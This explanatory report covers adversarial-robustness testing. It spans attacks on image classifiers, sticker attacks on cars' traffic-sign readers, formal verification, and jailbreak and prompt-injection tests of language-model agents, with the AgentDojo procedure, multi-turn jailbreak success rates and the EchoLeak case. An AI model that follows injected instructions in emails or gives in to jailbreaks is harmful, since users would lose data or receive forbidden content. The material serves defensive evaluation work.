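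A fixed set of attacks lets testers compare models, but it can miss weaknesses specific to one defence. RobustBench therefore lists the AutoAttack result next to the best known result, which may come from an adaptive attack. MeanSparse, a defence that modifies an already trained network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. When testers replaced its non-smooth step with a smooth approximation, the score fell to 73.10% and the model lost first place. The score of a defence based on differential equations fell further, from 71.28% to 64.20%, when testers created altered images on the model it was built from and tried them on the defended version.

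AutoAttack is thus a reasonable minimum for an image classifier. If the developer has added anything unusual to the model, such as a filter or randomness, the tester also needs an adaptive attack. RobustBench describes adaptive tests as very time-consuming and impossible to standardise, so it restricts the kinds of model it accepts to those for which a standard attack gives a fair estimate. If the sign reader contains a component that RobustBench would not accept, its developer cannot rely on a standard attack to give a fair estimate.

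### How much robustness has improved

In April 2026, the most robust model on RobustBench's main list classified 93.68% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without an attack and 73.71% under attack at an L-infinity limit of 8/255. An undefended model classified 94.78% correctly without an attack and none under attack. The best-known early result, from adversarial training in 2018, was 44.04% under attack.

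| Year of publication | Best robust accuracy published so far |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% |
| 2020 | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 73.71% |

The newest entries date from 2024. Researchers may have stopped adding them because further gains require too many resources, or because they have moved on to language models.

Much of the progress came from larger networks and more data. The leading model used 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The best score for a network of the same design as the 2018 entry, trained without extra images, is 58.04%, from 2022. That is 14 points above the 2018 result, or about half the total gain. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) similarly argues that the entries differ so much in network design, training budget and synthetic data that it is hard to tell what the training method contributed. It also cites evidence that large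 synthetic datasets can make robustness estimates too optimistic.

Harder tasks are still far from solved. On CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of small pictures in 100 classes, the best robust accuracy listed on RobustBench is 42.66%.

Recent work has also overturned older results. Diffusion purification uses an image generator to clean a picture before the model classifies it. Talluri reports that Kassis and others showed in 2025 that its apparent robustness collapsed once testers computed the gradients correctly and took enough random samples. Athalye and colleagues had described the same mistakes seven years earlier. Talluri also reports that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, can hide gradients under certain training settings. Testers therefore have to check each model, even if its training method has a good reputation.

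### Can software do the searching?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. Carlini and others tested this in 2025 by asking AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code, to break published defences. According to Talluri's summary, the agent that did best on simplified exercises defeated 75% of them but only 13% of defences in their original research code. A stronger language model defeated 54% of the exercises and 21% of the defences in original code. The agents did worse on the original code partly because it was untidy, with libraries and incompatible versions to deal with.

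Language models' hacking skills have improved quickly since then, so these percentages are probably out of date. Based on these results, a tester might use an agent as an additional attacker. Anyone can easily confirm a successful attack by running the altered image through the model, but a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness because the agent may not have got the code to run.

Talluri's own software, AUTO-ART, has more than 50 attacks and screens models for hidden gradients before running the attacks that take the most computation. In Talluri's tests, 92% of the screening's warnings were correct. This figure does not measure how many cases of hidden gradients the screening missed, which matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a good score. The software's quick measure of robustness agreed fairly well with AutoAttack, with a rank correlation of at least 0.81, which corresponds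 to about nine in ten pairs of models in the same order. That is good enough to decide which models to test first, but not to replace testing them.

### Stickers and posters on real signs

The attacker assumed for the sign reader can alter a sign but cannot change pixels inside the camera. A printed sticker has to work from many distances and angles, in changing light, and after the camera has processed the picture. Researchers have mostly studied hiding attacks, which make the system miss a real sign, and appearing attacks, which make it detect a sign of the attacker's choice.

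*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful attack on a commercial system, in which altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one car in real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a wider test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They reproduced three published hiding attacks and tried them on four recent car models from popular brands in the United States.

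The team had no access to the cars' software, so they created the stickers using two public models and hoped that the effect would carry over to the cars. Researchers call this a transfer attack. With two types of sign, there were 30 combinations to test, and the team drove past each altered sign three times. Every car recognised the unaltered signs on every run. The attack worked all three times in two combinations, both involving STOP signs and the same car, and never worked in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers.

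No attack hid a speed-limit sign in any of 54 runs. This is encouraging for systems like the sign reader, but an attack that fails three times in a row for one combination could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. All the tests also took place on sunny afternoons at 5 miles per hour. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems generous, because they count all the cars the brands sold and assume that those cars behave like the few models tested.

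One reason for the low success rate seems to be that the cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to each parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the camera could recognise the sign, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once.

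If the attack works with probability p at each of n independent moments, the chances of success for the whole system are:

Hiding: pⁿ

Appearing: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment has a 35% chance of hiding the sign. An appearing attack that works 10% of the time at each moment has a 65% chance of making a false sign appear. Real camera frames are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect. Using their own formulas, Wang and colleagues found that some attacks with reported success rates of about 50 to 90% succeeded 6.6% of the time or less, even when the attacker knew the model.

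A test that averages errors over single frames would therefore overstate the danger of attacks that hide a sign and understate the danger of false signs. The tester should instead count errors in the speed limit displayed when the car passes the sign, because that is what matters to the driver. The test also needs two controls: an unaltered sign and a sign with an ordinary sticker of the same size. If the ordinary sticker causes as many errors as the attacker's, the errors come from covering part of the sign, and the attacker's design adds nothing.

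The 6.67% figure is also based on an attacker who never practises on the target. Someone who buys the same model of car can test stickers in private and use only the one that works.

### Do pixel limits describe real attackers?

Many researchers object that real attackers do not care whether they change each pixel by at most 8/255. A sticker covering 5% of a 32 by 32 picture affects about 154 colour values. If it changes each by half the brightness range, the total change has an L2 length of about 6.2, more than twelve times the usual limit of 0.5. The change also far exceeds the L-infinity limit, so a model can do well on RobustBench without being tested on anything like this sticker.

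Robustness to one kind of change does not guarantee robustness to another. Talluri cites a benchmark by Dai and others that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing. The worst of 180 conditions is a harsh standard, and some of the attacks were strong, but this failure was not visible in the average scores.

RobustBench replies that work on pixel limits has also helped with other problems, such as reusing models for new tasks and withstanding changes that the models had not met in training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) provides some evidence for this. It changed the design and training of image models to improve robustness under an L-infinity limit, and robustness to L1 and L2 attacks, which the models had not been trained on, improved even more. (L1 limits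 the sum of all the changes.) These are still pixel limits, so the result is little evidence of how the models would handle stickers.

A better argument for pixel limits is that they are exact, so two laboratories can run the same test and get comparable results. Small changes also almost never alter the correct answer, while larger ones can make it unclear, for instance when a sticker covers half of the number. Pixel tests also reveal weaknesses early and with few resources.

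The developer of the sign reader can use the pixel test to compare versions of the model and find weak spots. To support the claim about the complete system, the developer needs to test it with printed stickers that cover no more than a set share of the sign.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

Adversarial training is the main method behind the leading RobustBench results. Ordinary training chooses the model's parameters θ to make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training first looks for the worst permitted change δ to each image and then makes the loss on the changed images small:

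minimise over θ the average of [maximum over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ)]

Under an L-infinity limit ε, every value of δ lies between −ε and ε. The developer usually approximates the inner maximum with PGD, which makes training slower. Training against a weak attack produces a weak defence. Tramèr and colleagues found that several combinations of adversarial training with another defence were less robust than adversarial training alone.

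Adversarially trained models usually make more mistakes on clean images than ordinary models do. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The table shows the average loss of accuracy on clean images.

| Images and limit | Loss, including similar designs | Loss, identical designs only |
|---|---|---|
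| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |

The figures for identical designs are more reliable but rest on only nine or ten models in two of the four rows. Bunzel also took the ordinary models' accuracy from published sources instead of training those models under the same conditions. Some of the robust models had extra training images, so the comparison may understate how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust.

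The measured loss in accuracy depends heavily on which undefended model is used for comparison. RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 model is only 1.1 points less accurate on clean images than the undefended model on the same list, but that undefended model is smaller and did not have the 300 million extra images. The leading model is 5.8 points less accurate than the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's data, which reaches 99.5%.

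Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Tsipras and others argued in 2019 that it is, while Pang and others argued in 2022 that a suitable definition of robustness could reconcile robustness with accuracy. Bunzel's data partly support both views. The accuracy gap has narrowed over time, and in two cases a robust model was about 0.4 points more accurate than its matched ordinary model. On average, though, the robust models were less accurate on every dataset and under every limit.

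A developer has to decide whether the protection is worth the extra errors on clean images. Suppose adversarial training gave the sign reader its 98.0% clean accuracy and 54.0% robust accuracy, and an ordinary version gets 99.0% of clean images right but none under attack. The robust version makes 100 more errors per 10,000 clean signs. It makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about 1.8% of the signs, or one in 55.

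Hardly any road has that many altered signs, so the ordinary model would make fewer errors overall. But an attacker can choose a dangerous junction and a sign where a misreading does the most harm, while many ordinary errors do little harm. A developer who expects such attacks may therefore accept the lower accuracy, or keep the ordinary model and add a safeguard outside it, such as the map check.

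## Proving that no small change alters the output

An attack search can prove that a model fails, but not that it withstands every change within a limit. In the sign reader's illustrative test, 540 of 1,000 images survived every attack at a limit of 8/255. Some of those 540 may still have a harmful version that the attacks missed. Trying every version is impossible. Each brightness value can take up to 17 levels within the limit, so a picture with 3,072 values has up to 17^3,072 permitted versions, a number with about 3,780 digits. A verifier is a program that analyzes all of these versions at once and can sometimes prove that none of them changes the answer.

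### The property to be proved

The usual proof is about one model, one input and one limit. For an image x that the model assigns to class c, and an L-infinity limit ε, the property is:

For every x′ with |x′(i) − x(i)| ≤ ε at every position i, the model's answer for x′ is c.

Verifiers compare the scores the system gives to each possible answer. If the score for "50" stays higher than the score for "80" at every permitted x′, no permitted change can turn the answer from "50" to "80". The verifier repeats this check for every other speed limit. *ISO/IEC 24029-2* covers formal methods of this kind.

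A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample or no decision. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods, which always find the right answer given enough time, from conservative methods, which are faster but may fail to prove a true property.

### Interval bounds on a tiny network

The simplest conservative method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Consider a network with two inputs and one output, where ReLU is a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero:

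h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 − h2

The original input is x1 = 1.0 and x2 = 0.5, which gives y = 1.0. If each input can change by at most 0.1, x1 lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x2 in [0.4, 0.6]. The tester wants to prove that y always exceeds 0.7.

1. The sum x1 + x2 lies in [1.3, 1.7], and so does h1.
2. The difference x1 − x2 lies in [0.3, 0.7], and so does h2.
3. The output y is at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

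The property is true, but the lower bound of 0.6 is too low to prove it. Both ReLU inputs are positive throughout, so y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2 · x2, which lies in [0.8, 1.2]. The interval method gives a looser bound because it treats h1 and h2 as independent. It combines the smallest h1, which needs x1 = 0.9, with the largest h2, which needs x1 = 1.1. In a deep network, this looseness can build up from layer to layer until the bounds are useless.

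### Tighter bounds and case-splitting

A better method keeps track of what the values have in common. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes one such method, which represents a set of values as a centre plus movements along fixed directions. With e1 and e2 each between −1 and 1, the tiny network becomes:

x1 = 1.0 + 0.1 · e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.1 · e2

h1 = 1.5 + 0.1 · e1 + 0.1 · e2

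h2 = 0.5 + 0.1 · e1 − 0.1 · e2

y = 1.0 + 0.2 · e2

The e1 terms cancel, and y lies in [0.8, 1.2], which is exact.

This works so well only because neither ReLU ever switches off. If x2 instead lies in [0.8, 1.2], then x1 − x2 lies in [−0.3, 0.3], so the second ReLU may or may not set its input to zero. The true minimum of y is 1.6, but plain intervals only prove that y is at least 1.4. A verifier can improve this bound with a relaxation, which replaces the bent ReLU curve with a straight line that is never below it. Here the line gives h2 ≤ 0.5 · (x1 − x2) + 0.15, so y ≥ 0.5 · x1 + 1.5 · x2 − 0.15, which is at least 1.5.

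To close the remaining gap, the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If x1 − x2 is positive or zero, y = 2 · x2, which is at least 1.6. If it is negative, h2 is zero and y = x1 + x2, which is at least 1.7. Together, the two cases prove that the minimum is exactly 1.6.

Splitting takes a lot of computation because every uncertain ReLU can double the number of cases. Twenty can give about a million cases, and 300 can give about 2 × 10^90. A good verifier avoids most of these by computing bounds for a group of cases and splitting further only if the bounds are too loose. It can also split the inputs. In the original example, cutting the range of x1 into thirds raises the interval bound from 0.6 to about 0.73, which is enough to prove that y exceeds 0.7. Splitting the inputs is practical for a network with five inputs but not for an image network with 3,072.

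Better programming cannot remove the problem entirely. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2017 proof that verification is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Developers of verifiers for large networks therefore usually accept that some true properties will go unproved.

### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the tester has proved that no change within the chosen limit alters the output. The true robust accuracy on the test inputs is at least as high as the certified accuracy and no higher than the accuracy measured under an attack search.

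Suppose a verifier examines the sign reader's 540 surviving images. It proves the property for 410, finds counterexamples for 30 that the attacks had missed, and runs out of time on 100. The certified accuracy is 41.0%, and the true robust accuracy on the full test set lies between 41.0% and 51.0%. Running the attacks first saves time because the verifier can skip images for which an attack has already disproved the property.

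*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six image classifiers. The classifiers' developer had trained them to make proofs easier and gave the verifier up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per model. The upper figure in the table's last column assumes that every image on which the verifier ran out of time was safe.

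| Images and L-infinity limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 66.0 to 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 60.3 to 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 35.5 to 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 34.6 to 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 27.8 to 30.2% |
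| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 28.4 to 32.4% |

In the first two rows, the wide network has lower certified accuracy but may be more robust, because the verifier ran out of time on 14% of its images. Certified accuracy therefore depends partly on the verifier and its time limit. The 2,994 unfinished attempts alone would take about 35 days if one computer ran them one after another.

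Training a network so that its robustness can be proved also greatly lowers its ordinary accuracy. At 8/255, the standard network classifies 57.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.5%. RobustBench's leading model classifies 93.7% of clean images correctly and 73.7% under attack. It is probably more robust, although the 73.7% is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy.

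### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoid analysing the inside of the network. They turn an existing classifier, the base model, into a new one that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote. The certificate applies to this smoothed classifier. It uses an L2 limit and is obtained as follows:

1. Choose a noise level σ and train the base model on images with that much normally distributed noise.
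2. Make a small batch of noisy copies of the test image, for example 100, and note the most common answer.
3. Make a larger batch with fresh noise and count how many copies get the same answer.
4. From the count, compute a lower bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer. Choose in advance the error probability α, the accepted chance that the true probability is below the bound.
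5. If p is above one half, compute the radius within which the vote cannot change. Otherwise, issue no certificate.

The radius is:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and grows as p approaches 1.

Suppose σ = 0.5, α = 0.001, and all 1,000 noisy copies of a 50 sign get the answer "50". If each copy had probability p of getting that answer, all 1,000 would get it with probability p^1,000. Setting this equal to 0.001 gives p = 0.001^(1/1,000), or about 0.9931. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9931) is about 2.46, the radius is 0.5 × 2.46, or about 1.23. If only 990 copies agreed, the radius would fall to about 0.99.

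The formula assumes the worst base model consistent with the measured p. When an attacker shifts the image by a distance d, the noisy copies all shift by the same distance. Cohen and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the share of copies with the original answer falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. For the 50 sign, this share is about 68% at a distance of 1.0 and 50% at the certified radius. They also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

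A radius of 1.23 does not cover every change permitted by the sign reader's L-infinity limit of 8/255, because such changes can have an L2 length of up to 1.74. With 100,000 agreeing copies, the radius would be about 1.91, which is enough to cover them all. This takes a hundred times as much work but increases the radius by only about half.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reported the following results for the best noise level at each radius:

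| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. Certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies took 110 seconds, so 1,000 images would have taken about 31 hours. An ordinary prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier declined to answer for 12% of images. An attacker who stays inside the radius can make the classifier decline more often, so blank displays should be counted separately in any claim about the sign reader.

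A major advantage of smoothing is that it works with any base model, however large. But its certificates can be wrong. With α = 0.001, up to one in 1,000 attempts on average may produce a false one. The sign reader would also have to run the vote in the car, because the certificate does not apply to the base model alone.

### Results of the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run verifiers on rented computers of equal cost. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 sets of problems in its main track. The 2025 edition had eight teams and 16 sets, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines adjustable straight-line bounds with case-splitting on a graphics processor. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 and finding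 counterexamples for 1,182. The table shows some of its results.

| Networks | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 each | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photograph classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
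| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The largest network, VGG-16, had 138 million parameters. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit for such proofs at a few thousand neurons, which is too low for at least some networks. But the VGG-16 result covers only 18 problems, some of which allowed a change to just one pixel. The type of network, its training and the size of the permitted change can matter more than the number of parameters.

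The traffic-sign row is relevant to the sign reader's developer. The networks in this row use only +1 or −1 for most of their internal values so that they can run on small devices. The best of them gets about 96% of German signs right, but no tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties, and α,β-CROWN disproved 36. The problems used only nine images, each at five limits, so the results are reason for caution about this type of network but don't estimate how often it fails.

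The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool, suggest what a non-specialist could achieve. It runs a PGD attack and then computes bounds without splitting cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Its simplicity may not explain the whole shortfall, since it had no successful results on several sets.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The scoring cannot catch every mistake, because a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems, while the winner claimed 123. The people who supplied those problems had removed most images with known counterexamples, and warn that the set may therefore fail to expose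 faulty verifiers. A tester should run two independent tools on the same model and include some cases with known answers. Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions will require each tool to output a proof that another program can check.

### Aviation

Aviation is the best-known application, partly because some aircraft systems have few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks take five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and recommend turns to avoid a collision. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how researchers used Reluplex, the first verifier of its kind for deep networks, to check ten properties of early versions. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds each. Many of these properties cover a region of possible encounters, which is far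 more useful than a guarantee around one recorded encounter.

The manufacturer Collins Aerospace supplied another set of problems, based on networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. One property requires the estimate to stay stable when some sensor readings change by 5 to 40%. Others limit how the estimate may respond to a steady shift in the readings or require it to stay within an expected range. Seven tools decided all 62 problems, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for 17. Collins Aerospace presents this as a realistic use in future aircraft systems, so the results do not show that a verified network is already in service.

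According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the European aviation regulator EASA asks in its guidance for verification against a formal specification and evidence of stable behaviour across all the conditions in which the system will operate. Proofs can supply part of that evidence, but they usually cover a single decision, whereas an aircraft receives a new recommendation after each movement. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) cites a 2022 analysis by Bak and Tran that examined this repeated cycle of recommendation and movement and found an early ACAS Xu network prototype unsafe.

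### What a certificate covers

A robustness certificate for one picture of a sign covers only that picture. The sign reader's certified accuracy of 41.0% is therefore an estimate from a sample, with a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 44% for new images of the same kind. If the test images all come from sunny days, proofs for them don't show how well the model works in snow. A certificate can also apply to a wrong answer, because a model may misread a sign the same way under every permitted change. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct answers.

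A certificate can be almost irrelevant if the chosen limit is too small. One set of problems in the competition involves slight movements or turns of a robot's camera. Six tools found proofs for at least 92 of its 100 problems, but the permitted movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. The sticker described earlier has an L2 length of about 6.2, which is far outside the smoothing radius of 1.23.

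Researchers can define the property to cover more realistic changes. In another set of problems, an image generator slants handwritten digits, and the verifier checks the generator and the classifier together. A proof covers every image that the generator can produce within the limit, so the changes it covers are only as realistic as the generator makes them. Six tools decided all 72 problems in this set. The developer of a sign reader could try the same method with a generator that adds rain to images.

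The certificate also covers only the model, not a wet lens, the software that crops and resizes the picture, the map check or the display. Even the model in the car may differ from the one in the proof. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, and a developer may round the parameters further to fit the model on a small chip. The organisers of VNN-COMP had to specify the software version and the tolerance for checking counterexamples because results very close to a boundary can change with these details. The tester should therefore verify the exact file that goes into the product and treat very narrow margins as unproved.

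### Attempts with language models

The number of possible texts grows quickly with length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a proof covering all texts up to some length is therefore infeasible unless the set of texts has a structure that the verifier can use.

One approach is to verify a small part of the system. A set of 1,080 problems in VNN-COMP used two classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, which could screen messages before they reach a larger model. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other handles medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence and several rewordings into lists of 30 numbers. The verifier then checks whether the classifier's output stays the same for all values in a box around those lists. The two best tools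 decided every case, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. A counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examined a larger model, GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It certified bounds on attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token draws on the others, in the model's early layers. These bounds do not guarantee anything about the text that GPT-2 finally writes.

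Smoothing is also harder with text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that normally distributed noise has no clear meaning for separate tokens. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, instead changes random characters in several copies of a request and combines the answers. Its original certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because the success rate of real attacks falls gradually, and assumes instead that the attack fails with at least a minimum probability. The new certificate is more believable, but it depends on measurements of known attacks. It would not apply if an attacker found requests that survive such edits better.

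*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) claims a guarantee for a related defence that also works with models whose parameters are secret. The October 2026 overview *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* finds that most defences of language models lack provable guarantees, but predicts that proving individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

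For the mail assistant, even a proof that small edits can't change the output would not cover the main threat, because an attacker can add a whole paragraph of hidden instructions. The developer can get a firmer guarantee from a fixed rule outside the model, such as one that blocks every message to a new recipient until the user approves it. That rule is ordinary code, so the developer can check that no output of the model gets around it.

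*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims instead to put an upper bound on the probability of rare harmful outputs. Such a bound could help support a claim like "at most one harmful answer in 100,000", but even if the probability is low, an attacker might still find an input that produces a harmful answer.

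## Testing language models and agents against hostile text

An image test can cap the change to each brightness value at 8/255, but text has no equivalent limit. The number of changed characters is a poor guide to how much the meaning changes, because inserting "not" into a sentence reverses its meaning, while a dozen typing errors may leave it intact. Often there is also no original text to compare with, for example when someone writes an entire newsletter and sends it to the mail assistant.

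Language models also receive instructions and data through the same channel. For each request, the mail assistant's software joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the incoming mail into one text, which the model processes as a single sequence of tokens. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. The mail assistant might therefore carry out a command in a message it was only meant to summarise.

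### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim of hostile text, which can arrive through an email, a web page or the output of a tool (a function the model can call, such as a calendar search). The tests differ because the two attackers have different access. A user sees each answer and can try again at once, while someone who sends a hostile email has to write it in advance and may never learn what the assistant did with it.

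Prompt injection has also affected commercial products. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an injection extract data without any action by the user.

Researchers do not use the term "prompt injection" uniformly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) calls attacks that users type into the chat "direct" prompt injections and attacks through third-party material "indirect" ones. Readers therefore need to know who the attacker was to interpret a published injection rate.

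### Testing for jailbreaks

The tester prepares a list of requests that the model should refuse, such as "write a fraudulent invoice", and tries to get the model to comply with each one. An attempt succeeds only if the answer contains the forbidden content, so it fails if the model agrees to help but then writes something useless to the attacker.

Many tests send each request once, but a real user can rephrase it or approach it gradually over a conversation. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models from five companies with about 30,000 single requests and nearly 7,000 attacks spread over several turns, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single requests and 73% of the time over several turns. The success rate rose from a few per cent to nearly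 25% for GPT-5.4, and from a few per cent to between 11% and 16% for the Claude models.

Amazon's three Nova models did better against multi-turn attacks than single-turn ones, probably because the two tests used different attacks. Otherwise, an attacker with several turns could do at least as well by using the first for the best single request. A tester therefore needs both tests. Settings also matter, as switching on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved its multi-turn rate of 88%.

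An overall rate can also hide changes between topics. In multi-turn tests, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessor in conversations about biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. (A system card is the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model.)

### A procedure for agents

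An agent is a language model that can use tools to act, as the mail assistant does. A test for prompt injection has five steps:

1. List every source of untrusted text. For the mail assistant, these include message bodies, subject lines, attachments, calendar invitations, senders' names and any web pages it opens.
2. Define the forbidden outcomes, such as sending an unauthorised message, revealing another mail or leaving an urgent message out of a summary.
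3. Plant hostile content in realistic tasks, at points where an outsider could really write something.
4. Judge by what the agent did. If it promises to ignore the hostile mail but forwards the files anyway, the attack has succeeded.
5. Record how many of the user's tasks the agent completes with and without the attack.

Suppose the testers pair each of 40 of the mail assistant's tasks with each of ten forbidden outcomes and run each pair once. The assistant completes 90% of these tasks without an attack. The table shows the 400 results (all figures are illustrative).

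| | Attacker's goal not reached | Attacker's goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| **User's task completed** | 340 | 6 |
| **User's task not completed** | 52 | 2 |

The attack success rate is 8 in 400, or 2.0%, which is above the claim's limit of 1 in 100. In six of those eight cases, the assistant also did what the user wanted, so the user would have had little reason to suspect an attack. In the 52 cases in the bottom left, the assistant failed to do the user's task. About 40 of the 400 runs would have failed without an attack, so the hostile mails probably caused about a dozen of these failures.

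### How AgentDojo works

Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo to automate tests of this kind. It simulates four environments with dummy data and working tools. Each environment has user tasks and injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment.

| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
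| Workspace (mail, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

These 629 cases provide less evidence than 629 independent tests would, because they all reuse the same 27 goals. If an agent refuses one Workspace goal every time, that alone determines the results of 40 cases.

The attack text goes into marked places in the data, such as the body of an email that the agent has to read. After each run, a short program compares the environment with its state before the run, for example to see whether the outbox now contains a message to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge, because a successful injection might hijack the judge too.

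AgentDojo reports three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes without an attack. Utility under attack is the share of combinations of user task and attack in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted. The targeted attack success rate is the share of these combinations in which the attacker achieves their goal. In the table for the mail assistant, these figures would be 90%, 85% and 2.0%.

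In the original AgentDojo tests in 2024, every model completed less than 66% of the tasks when not under attack. Attacks succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best agents, and a separate attack detector cut this to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to hijack, possibly because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to do it. AgentDojo can check whether an agent is able to do the attacker's task by giving it that task as an ordinary request, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes. The same paper reports over 900 combinations of user tasks and attacker's tasks, so results from different versions of AgentDojo may not match.

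### The US government's tests

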